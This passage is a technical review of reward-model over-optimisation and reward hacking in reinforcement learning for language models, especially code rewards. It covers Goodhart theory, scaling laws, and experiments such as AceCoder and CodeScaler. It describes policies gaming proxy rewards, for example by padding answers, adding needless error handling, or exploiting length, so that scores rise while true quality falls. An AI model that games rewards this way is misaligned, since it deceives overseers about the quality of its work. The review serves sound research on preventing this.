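Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a version of this for policy-gradient training. Reward variance is the variance of the scores across the outputs a policy writes for one prompt. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to this variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. This limit applies to true quality as well as to the proxy, however accurate the ranking is. They also show that training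 with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong, if the inaccurate reward scores a single good output much higher than everything else.

In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on general instructions, using a strong reward model (the gold reward) to stand in for true quality. They trained five proxy rewards on different data and made a sixth by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. The squeezed reward ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of 0.11. The best of the five trained proxies ranked only 66% of pairs correctly on the policy's own outputs, with a variance of 0.63. The policy improved significantly more slowly when trained on the squeezed reward than on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy worked better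 than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the benefit of the proxies levelled off sooner, and true quality could fall.

Across all the rewards, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one epoch, and a simple average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy therefore still matters, but it is a weak predictor of learning speed on its own.

Measured accuracy also depended heavily on the test data. Among the five trained proxies, the one with the highest accuracy on an existing dataset, 76%, had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own outputs, 59%. Razin and colleagues found that proxies of this kind worked poorly as training rewards and tended to cause reward hacking. This is a direct reason not to rely on fixed-data agreement, although the evidence comes from chat responses, not code.

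The main experiment used a training method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO does, which should reduce the variance problem, but dividing amplifies meaningless differences in reward as well as useful ones.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward might separate code that crashes from code that runs, and give about 0.95 to everything that runs. A weak policy whose code often crashes would learn quickly from this reward, but a strong policy whose code almost always runs would learn very little. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward can depend on the starting policy. A reward can also become less useful during a single run, as the policy stops writing the programs that the reward separates well.

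### Noise, rare programs and extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) quotes a common wording of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The law covers several mechanisms, which differ in how much harm they do and in what prevents them.

The mildest cause is selection for noise. Suppose a score is true quality plus a random error, because the reward reacts slightly to variable names or the order of functions. The program with the top score is then likely to have both high quality and an error in its favour. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best-scoring of 100 programs has an expected score of about 3.5 and an expected quality of about 1.8. The score overstates the improvement by a factor of two, but quality does improve, and it improves further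 with more selection. Such random error is also hard for a policy to learn from, since a variable name that happens to raise the score in one task doesn't help in the next.

Rare exploitable programs do more harm. Program C, for example, wraps elaborate error handling around a wrong method. In the reward's training data, careful error handling probably went with correct code. The reward's mistake matters only when a policy uses error handling without the competence that used to accompany it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calls this step amplification, and points out that the policy needs no representation of the reward's weakness. It only has to keep whatever scored well. A feature like this can also carry over from task to task, which makes it easier to learn than noise.

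Heavy-tailed error is the extreme case. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If true quality is not also heavy-tailed, these policies are barely better than the starting policy because they are so close to it. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

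The proof works by making extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion programs. Raising their probability to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average score and produces a KL divergence of about 0.013. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000,000 to one in a million adds about as much, with a divergence of only 0.00003. If the chance of a score above t is e^(−t) instead, the divergence stays near 1 however large t is. A KL penalty can therefore control the exponential case, but it has almost no effect in a heavy-tailed case such as 1/t³.

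A learned code reward could have such a tail if it scored speed as a reference program's running time divided by the new program's predicted running time. Most scores would lie near 1, but a program predicted to finish almost instantly could score in the thousands, even if its output was wrong. A yes/no classifier avoids this problem because its score lies between 0 and 1, whereas a Bradley–Terry score is unbounded.

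The evidence suggests that ordinary reward models' scores don't have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two language reward models and found that the distributions were mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and neither reward model was built for code.

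Bounded scores rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but rare exploitable programs can still make the reward fail, as in the three-program example, where every score lies between 0 and 1.

Maximising a reward can also fail when its error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality has no upper limit, and the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. But they think independence fails in practice. In their example of what can follow, the reward is right on average at every level of quality, but its scores are noisy for middling outputs and exact for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go to middling outputs whose scores were raised by noise, so quality stays in the middling range however strong the selection. Something similar could happen with code if short, clean solutions were easy to judge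 and long, half-working ones were not.

### When the ranking can hold

None of these results makes failure inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that a single number can perfectly represent the ordering a task needs. An imperfect reward can also preserve the ranking if its errors are small on every program the policy can write.

Suppose each of those programs has a score within δ of its true quality. Let y be the program with the highest score and y* the one with the highest true quality. Then

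q(y) ≥ r(y) − δ ≥ r(y*) − δ ≥ q(y*) − 2δ

so even full maximisation loses at most 2δ. The reward also correctly orders every pair whose true qualities differ by more than 2δ, at any pressure. If quality is simply 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, any δ below one half gives a perfect ranking. This condition is much stronger than a good benchmark result, because it concerns the worst error and not the average. The results on near misses suggest that present learned code rewards don't meet it.

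A weaker condition is that no badly overrated program is within reach. Without program C, average quality in the example would rise steadily to 0.9 as pressure increased. If C exists but is rare, the tilting formula gives the pressure at which the policy writes it as often as A:

k = log [π₀(A) / π₀(C)] / (r(C) − r(A))

The pressure needed is 160 when program C has a probability of 2%, and about 1,000 when its probability is one in a billion. Making C 20 million times rarer therefore raises the pressure needed only about sixfold, so rarity alone is poor protection against a policy that reaches the optimum.

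Actual training is more limited, because it can reinforce only what the policy samples. A run that draws half a million programs has about a 0.05% chance of sampling a program whose initial probability is one in a billion. On this view, the danger in the formula comes mostly from programs that real training never samples, and stopping early keeps it from reaching them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a similar argument about far more powerful systems. They prove that, under their assumptions, maximising a fixed and imperfect objective leads to disaster only when the system is extremely capable, and that limiting its capabilities to the right degree produces valuable results.

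A policy that would almost never write an overrated program by chance may still reach one by small steps. For example, it may never produce a full page of useless error handling by chance. But if one unnecessary check raises the score a little, training makes programs with one check common, and the policy can then easily sample programs with two. The reward only has to make the same small error each time a check is added. A benchmark of unrelated programs is unlikely to reveal this error, since it seldom contains a series of programs that differ only in how much of one feature they have.

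## What have experiments outside code measured?

The theory does not establish how far a policy can be optimised against a real reward model before quality starts to fall. Researchers have measured this mostly on chat assistants, by training a policy on one reward model and scoring its outputs with a better one.

### A reward model in place of human judges

Tracking over-optimisation with human judges would require new ratings at every stage of training, which is expensive. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human judges. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the method that most later experiments use.

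Gao and colleagues used a model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and defined its scores as true. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller model, using best-of-N selection or PPO, and tracked the gold score throughout.

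The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues define a distance from the starting policy,

d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

and fit one formula for each method:

- best-of-N selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in average gold reward over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. α sets how fast R rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own α and β.

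For best-of-N, the KL divergence equals log N − (N − 1)/N. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula for the gold reward after seeing results up to N = 1,000, a divergence of about 6. The formula then correctly predicted the gold reward up to N = 60,000, a divergence of about 10.

The peak of the reinforcement-learning curve is where its slope is zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain there is βd

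With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak comes at d = e^1.5, or about 4.48.

| d | KL | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

At a KL of 4, a fifth of the way to the peak, the policy has 81% of its maximum gain. By a KL of 148, it has lost all of its gain. The formula is unreliable very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

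Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted reward models of every size, and β fell smoothly as size increased. The peak is very sensitive to β. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 106 and raises the best gain from 1.79 to 3.09.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped, but going over the same comparisons four times didn't. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

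At a given distance from the starting policy, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward the same. The penalty therefore worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, omitting the penalty from GRPO makes little difference to the gold reward as long as the developer stops training at the right moment, but finding that moment requires measuring the gold reward.

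KL was also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning reached and passed the peak at a much higher KL than best-of-N did, so a KL limit that is safe for best-of-N is little help in choosing a safe limit for training.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to the policy producing outputs outside the range the reward model was trained on, for example by writing ever longer answers after length has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because it would only slow the rise in gold reward.

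Their formula also implies that retraining the reward model as the policy changes would increase the gain. If developers split training into k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the final gain rises by βd log k. At the peak in the example, two stages would add 1.24 to the gain of 1.79. This assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the stages' distances sum to d. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction.

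### How preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule linking the gain to the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and the developer learns about them only through M comparisons. If the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K, its average gain can't exceed

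σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

K is in the minimum because a policy close to its starting point can shift only a limited amount of probability onto good answers. M is there because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The policy can at best pick the top answer among those compared, and the maximum of n normal draws grows only like √(2 log n).

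The smaller limit binds, so Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about log(pM), because optimising further adds no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Under this rule, ten times as much preference data raises the budget by only 2.3 units of KL.

They tested the dependence on M, the number of comparisons in the dataset, with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. About a third of the prompts concerned coding. For each of ten values of M, from 600 to 300,000, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only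 40%.

Some of that growth may come from the greater variety of prompts in the larger datasets. Every dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000.

Aouad and colleagues found the same trend after adding random noise that changed a third of the labels. This offers limited reassurance about code, because faulty tests don't produce random errors.

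The new law describes the height of the peak but not the fall after it, so it adds to the older formulas rather than replacing them. Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy to show that a policy can come close to the ceiling. This proxy equals the expected gold reward given all the comparisons, so maximising it never lowers expected quality, but that isn't guaranteed for a trained network. They also didn't train a policy. They selected or reweighted answers sampled from the starting model, at a KL of no more than about 9, so their experiments can't show what happens when training reaches new kinds of answer by small steps.

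### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

A developer choosing a reward model usually has its benchmark score but no over-optimisation curve. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how useful that score is. They trained ten reward models of 8 billion parameters on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold reward for the other nine, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs.

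For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on a fixed benchmark. They also optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the gold reward, and calculated the first policy's improvement as a fraction of the second's. The rank correlation between accuracy and this fraction was 0.753 for best-of-N and 0.610 for PPO. On code prompts, the correlations were 0.717 and 0.527. Proxies of similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

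These coefficients are not very precise. In another experiment with the same reward models and no KL penalty, the PPO coefficient was 0.484 instead of 0.610. But the gap between the two methods fits the theory, in which a reward can be good enough for light selection and still fail under stronger optimisation.

Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy predicted PPO results best when the benchmark paired very good answers with middling ones. For best-of-N, pairs of middling and poor answers were more informative. A code benchmark full of obviously wrong programs therefore probably predicts training results poorly. Expected calibration error correlated only weakly with results, at 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

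Wen and colleagues' proxies were closely related to their gold rewards. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) instead judged policies by their scores on ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and on most of them the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. They scored 113 reward models on it and used each to choose among 16 answers per task. Benchmark scores correlated with best-of-16 performance at 0.87.

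They also ran PPO with 17 of the reward models, starting from Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on the tasks they used to judge PPO. The table shows five of the runs. Its two task averages cover different tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
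|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 | Tulu only, labels flipped on purpose | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy, while one that scored 23 points lower improved it by about six points. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. PPO worked much worse when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or when it had learned from prompts unlike those in PPO training. The nine well-matched reward models with reasonable scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

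Malik and colleagues do not report a single correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results, but it can be calculated from their published scores. It is 0.72 across all 17 runs, but only because three of the reward models are very poor. Among the other 14 runs it is −0.72, while the correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results for the same group is 0.66. A benchmark can therefore identify very poor reward models without helping to choose among decent ones. The PPO scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out any later decline.

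*R-Align* (2026) compares two language models used as judges, which had similar scores on three preference benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with rewards from one judge kept improving on a set of tasks that included code. The policy trained with rewards from the other judge got much worse, although its reward also rose steadily.

The most recent experiment found that the more accurate judges were usually worse to train on. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied creative writing, using a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold reward and training smaller judges on its labels. Some of the smaller judges gave a verdict immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained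 on the immediate verdicts reached a higher peak gold rating.

In one pair of runs, where the judges and policy all had 4 billion parameters, the policies' Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins in paired comparisons, peaked at 961 and 803. After its peak, the policy trained on the reasoning judge had dropped to 501 by step 460. Earlier, less accurate versions of the reasoning judge could also be better to train on than the finished one.

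However, the gold judge itself gave immediate verdicts, and Raychev and colleagues trained it the same way as the judges that did better. Those judges may have shared some of its quirks, which would inflate their results. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. The experiment is better evidence that a judge's accuracy and its usefulness in training can diverge than evidence against reasoning judges.

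As a possible remedy, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, weight a reward model's ranking mistakes by their likely effect on a particular starting policy. The resulting scores usually predict training results better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak. They also found that credit for partly correct answers can hold a policy back if the policy starts out writing them much more often than fully correct ones. This could affect a code reward that gives credit for each test passed.

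### A correlation logged throughout training

Most of these experiments compare a reward model's accuracy before training with the final policy's performance. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) logged the relation between proxy and true reward throughout training. It used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions from 16 tasks.

Sahoo and Shenk used a fixed rule as their proxy, not a learned model. It added up the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of each answer. The true reward, which was not used in training, was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if the response contained no answer in the required form. They calculated the correlation between the two rewards over about 15,000 scored responses, using a moving window of 128.

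The smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the correlation stayed near zero throughout and ended at −0.02. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072.

The model had mostly stopped giving answers in the required form, which appeared in 90% of its responses before training and only 11% afterwards. The model was prompted to put its answer at the end, and responses were limited to 256 tokens. Because the proxy rewarded lengths beyond that limit, the responses grew until they filled it, and many may have been cut off before the answer. Among the roughly 35 responses that contained an answer, accuracy was 0.657, compared with 0.556 before training, but that sample is too small to show whether the model's legal reasoning had changed.

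The experiment shows how far a policy can follow a bad reward, but it can't show a good ranking deteriorating, because this proxy had almost no relation to correctness from the start. The correlation also became harder to interpret as training went on, because once nine in ten responses scored 0, the true reward hardly varied, which left little for the proxy to correlate with. Each window also mixed responses to 16 prompts, and a pooled AUROC has the same weakness. Sahoo and Shenk ran the training only once.

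Their true reward also reflected little of the damage. On the test questions, the model went from 50% right and 40% wrong to about 7% right and 4% wrong. Its average true reward fell only from 0.10 to about 0.03, because a missing answer scores better than a wrong one.

### What carries over to code

The basic design carries over well to code, and even improves there. The gold reward can be a test suite stronger than the one that supplied the reward model's training labels, and running it on samples from every checkpoint costs far less than asking people to judge them. A gold reward model may share errors with a proxy of the same design, and a policy that exploits a shared error scores higher on both. A test suite avoids this weakness because it checks what the program does, so comments and tidy formatting don't affect the result. It also treats a missing program as a failure, which avoids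 the problem with Sahoo and Shenk's true reward. However, even strong tests pass some wrong programs.

The limit on preference data probably applies to code too, in a modified form. A developer can easily produce code comparisons by pairing correct programs with wrong ones. For example, 16 correct and 16 wrong programs for one task make 256 pairs. But the bound from Aouad and colleagues depends on the number of different answers in the comparisons, which here is only 32. Adding more pairs from the same programs should therefore help much less than adding new programs and tasks.

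The fitted coefficients don't carry over to code because they describe particular reward models, prompts and training methods. Even within one setup, β changed with the size of the reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also can't hold for code at high KL, because it puts no lower limit on the gold reward. A policy that starts by solving 30% of its tasks can lose at most 30 percentage points, so its curve has to flatten out.

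Code may also respond differently to the choice of reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training the same policy in separate runs with general-purpose reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best chat results and about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics contest than the smallest, but results on code benchmarks differed by less than 1%. These reward models scored general answers rather than predicting test results, so a learned code reward could well have a larger effect, either good or bad.

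## What happened when learned rewards trained models to write short programs?

With short programs, researchers can cleanly compare a learned reward with tests by training the same policy on each and then running the programs that the two trained policies write. AceCoder made this comparison in February 2025 and found mixed results. Training with its learned reward made one policy worse at harder tasks than it had been before training. A year later, CodeScaler produced better policies by training with a learned reward than by training with tests.

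### AceCoder

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, generated coding problems with tests because they wanted far more than programming contests could supply. They took about 124,000 coding questions from existing datasets and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one and propose about 20 tests for it. Many of the tests were wrong, so they had a stronger model write one program per question and deleted every test that this program failed. They then dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests, which left 87,149 questions and 1.38 million tests.

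This filter makes the tests for a question agree, but they are only as good as the program used to filter them. If that program were `second_b`, the filter would delete the correct test on [5, 5, 3] and keep the tests that can't expose its mistake. Filtering still helped overall. With Llama 3.1 8B writing the programs, best-of-16 selection solved 47.7% of benchmark problems when the reward model was trained on filtered tests, compared with 45.2% for unfiltered tests.

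To make preference pairs, Zeng and colleagues sampled 16 programs per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and ran them. Let s⁺ be the share of tests that the better program passes and s⁻ the share that the worse one passes. A pair had to meet three conditions:

s⁺ > 0.8, s⁺ > s⁻ + 0.4 and s⁻ > 0

About 300,000 pairs met these criteria. Zeng and colleagues trained 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of AceCodeRM on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

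The rule keeps pairs with a clear winner, but it limits what the reward model can learn about programs that pass nearly every test and programs that pass none. A policy in training writes both. If a question has 16 tests, the better program has to pass at least 13, so it may itself be wrong. If it passes all 16, the worse program passes between one and nine. A program that passes 15 can therefore appear only as the better one, and AceCodeRM never learns to mark it down. Zeng and colleagues left out programs that fail every test because many of them fail over a small syntax error or a missing package.

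AceCodeRM worked well for selecting among sampled answers. Across several benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B solved 40.9% of problems with its single most likely answer and 49.3% when the 7-billion-parameter AceCodeRM selected one of 64 answers. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a stronger model, selection raised the share solved from 55.2% to 57.8%. A perfect selector would have reached 72.3% for Llama and 78.9% for Qwen.

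Larger samples didn't always help. On the benchmark MBPP-Plus, Llama's result fell from 64.3% at best-of-16 to 61.9% at best-of-64, although the highest reward score rises on average with more programs to choose from. Over-optimisation in best-of-N selection would produce this pattern, but the drop is small, and all of Llama's other results improved over that range except on the easier version of the same benchmark.

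Zeng and colleagues then trained each of three policies twice by reinforcement learning, once with AceCodeRM-7B as the reward and once with test results (1 if a program passed every test, otherwise 0). They used Reinforce++, a simplified relative of PPO, on the hardest quarter of their questions. The table gives average benchmark scores in per cent.

| Starting policy | Before training | Trained on AceCodeRM | Trained on tests |
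|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |

In the first two rows, the two rewards differ by less than a point. In the second row, best-of-16 selection with the reward model had raised the same policy to 57.6%, but training on that reward gained almost nothing, at least in a run of under six hours.

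The last row shows a real difference between training on AceCodeRM and training on tests. Both worked about equally well on HumanEval, a benchmark of simple functions, where they raised the base model's score from 61.6% to 83.5% (AceCodeRM) and 84.1% (tests). But on BigCodeBench's harder code-completion tasks, training on tests raised the score from 45.8% to 48.6%, while training on AceCodeRM lowered it to 41.9%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, training on AceCodeRM lowered the score from 28.7% to 25.7%, while training on tests barely changed it. Both policies were trained on the same questions with the same algorithm, so the questions can't explain the gap.

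Zeng and colleagues attribute the worse results to possible reward hacking. This is plausible, but benchmark scores can't confirm it, because a merely noisy reward can also make a policy worse. Another possibility is a mismatch between the policy and the reward model, which hurt PPO training in *RewardBench 2*. AceCodeRM was trained on programs written by an instruction-tuned model, and a base model may write quite differently.

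### How CodeScaler differs

Zhu and colleagues started with better tests. DeepCoder, their main dataset, has about 24,000 problems, each with at least five tests and an official solution that passes all of them. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on these test results with GRPO for 250 steps. They then paired programs the model wrote after the first 100 steps, treating one that passed every test as better than one that failed any. This gave 52,574 pairs, about a sixth as many as AceCoder had. Unlike AceCoder's rule, theirs allowed the worse program in a pair to be one that passed almost every test.

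They also added pairs in which the worse program was a solution to a different problem, to stop a policy from earning a high score with good code for the wrong task. These pairs either added roughly 30% to the number of examples or made up roughly 30% of the total; their description can be read both ways. They then trained Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (SkyworkRM), an existing general-purpose reward model, on all of these pairs.

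When CodeScaler serves as a training reward, two safeguards apply. The first is a validity check, which requires the response to contain exactly one block of code that Python's parser accepts. Running tests would catch broken code automatically, but a reward model might give it a high score if it looks plausible. Any response that fails the check counts as an empty program.

The second safeguard sets the reward. If z is the reward model's raw score, then

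reward = ln(1 + e^z) for valid code, and 0 for an empty program

Raw Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, so giving invalid code a 0 wouldn't always penalise it. If two valid programs scored −3 and −1, an invalid one would outscore both. The function converts −3 and −1 to 0.05 and 0.31, so both valid programs score higher than the invalid one. It also gives empty submissions a 0, which prevents one known form of gaming.

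The function changes the spacing between valid programs' scores but keeps their order, so it can't correct a wrong ranking. Programs with raw scores of −3 and −1 end up 0.26 apart, while programs with raw scores of 3 and 5 end up 1.96 apart. In a group that contains all four, GRPO's update therefore depends more on how the reward model ranks the high-scoring programs than on how it ranks the low-scoring ones.

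The validity check is weak because code can parse and still be wrong. Masud and colleagues describe a stronger check in Posterior-GRPO, a method that rewards good reasoning only when the resulting program passes its tests. CodeScaler can't use such a check on problems without tests.

Zhu and colleagues also kept the KL penalty that some recent recipes drop, because they found it stabilised training on a reward model. They set its coefficient, β, to 0.005, an eighth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*.

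### Results on problems with good tests

Zhu and colleagues trained policies with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters on the DeepCoder problems, using a different reward for each run. The table shows the average percentage of attempts that solved the problem on four benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and CodeForces.

| Reward | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
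| SkyworkRM | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Tests (pass or fail) | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.3 |

Training with CodeScaler's reward beats training with test results by 1.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 4.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. CodeScaler had learned only from programs written by the 8-billion-parameter model, so the larger gain at 14 billion is a good sign that it can judge another model's programs, although both models belong to the same family.

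CodeScaler's lead depends somewhat on the choice of benchmarks. An earlier version of the paper includes a fifth benchmark, LiveBench, where the 14-billion-parameter policy scored 42.9% after training on tests and 36.7% after training on CodeScaler. Counting LiveBench halves CodeScaler's lead at that size, to 2.1 points, but slightly increases it at 8 billion parameters.

An earlier paper, *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), reports that GRPO training gave clearly better results with a reward model trained on compiler data than with the raw compiler signal. The comparison used in-house sets of contest-style problems, so it is weaker evidence than results on public benchmarks.

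### Why might a learned reward beat the tests it learned from?

Zhu and colleagues credit CodeScaler's finer scores, which can still favour the most promising program when every program in a group fails.

The share of tests passed can be used as a reward to check this explanation, because it is also finer-grained than pass or fail but uses no learned model. Zhu and colleagues also trained policies with this reward, using DeepCoder and two datasets with model-written tests, KodCode and rStarCoder. These are the averages on the same four benchmarks.

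| Training problems | Policy | Tests, pass or fail | Tests, share passed | CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 8B | 37.0 | 36.9 | 38.6 |
| DeepCoder | 14B | 39.1 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| KodCode | 8B | 33.5 | 33.7 | 35.3 |
| KodCode | 14B | 37.7 | 37.2 | 39.4 |
| rStarCoder | 8B | 35.4 | 36.3 | 36.1 |
| rStarCoder | 14B | 38.4 | 41.2 | 40.6 |

CodeScaler beats the pass/fail reward in all six rows, by 2.0 points on average. It leads the partial-credit reward, which is the share of tests passed, by only 0.9 points on average and is slightly behind it on rStarCoder. Finer scores could explain most of the gain for the 14-billion-parameter policy on DeepCoder, but partial credit made no difference for the smaller policy on the same problems. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares the same two test-based rewards and finds that pass/fail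 does as well as partial credit or slightly better. A finer score therefore doesn't reliably help, and its value probably depends on whether it puts the wrong programs in a useful order.

Better labels are a second explanation, at least on KodCode and rStarCoder. Zhu and colleagues give an example from rStarCoder that asks for a program to count the ways to plant a row of 2n − 2 flowers so that exactly n in a row are of the same type. The problem allows n up to 30, but its tests stop at 9. A program that tries every possibility follows roughly 33,000 branches when n is 9, so it passes quickly and receives the full reward. At n = 30 it would follow about 10¹⁷ branches, too many to finish in time. A reward model trained on results from thorough tests, which slow programs fail, may give this program a lower score.

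One of their experiments supports this. They trained a second version of CodeScaler on programs labelled by KodCode's weaker tests, then used each version to train the 8-billion-parameter policy on rStarCoder. The policy averaged 36.1% with the original version, and 35.4% with either the second version or rStarCoder's own pass/fail tests. Weaker labels therefore removed the learned reward's whole advantage over the tests, though that advantage was less than one point.

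On DeepCoder, CodeScaler had a further advantage that it wouldn't have in normal use. Its training pairs came from the same problems that were later used to train the policies, and included labelled programs for many of them. It could therefore have identified correct solutions partly through memorisation. This can't explain its lead on the other two datasets, because its training pairs didn't come from their problems.

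Gaps of a point or less are weak evidence. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight attempts per problem, on 239 CodeContests problems and 467 CodeForces problems, and their tables have no error bars. Training the same policy again with a different random seed might change its results by as much as these gaps.

### Which parts of CodeScaler matter

CodeScaler differs from SkyworkRM in its safeguards and its extra training on code pairs. To separate the effects of the two, Zhu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter policy on SkyworkRM with the safeguards added, which raised the average from 29.3% to 32.0%. Replacing SkyworkRM with CodeScaler, while keeping the safeguards, raised it to 38.6%. So the safeguards account for about 2.7 points of the improvement and the extra training for about 6.6.

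Without those pairs, SkyworkRM remains well below the 37.0% achieved with tests, even with safeguards. The safeguards are worth having, but they mainly remove a source of bad scores and don't make the remaining scores more accurate.

The experiment on how to label pairs was less conclusive. In one variant, a program counted as correct if it passed more than 70% of its tests, which is closer to AceCoder's rule. The policy trained on this variant averaged 37.9%, against 38.6% for the strict version. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower score to wrong programs being labelled correct. But the looser variant did better on CodeForces (21.4% against 19.6%) and CodeContests (35.0% against 33.9%), which have the harder problems. Its average was lower only because it scored almost five points lower on MBPP, so the small difference is weak evidence for strict labels.

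### Two failures that look alike

SkyworkRM and AceCodeRM both trained worse policies than tests did, but they failed in different ways.

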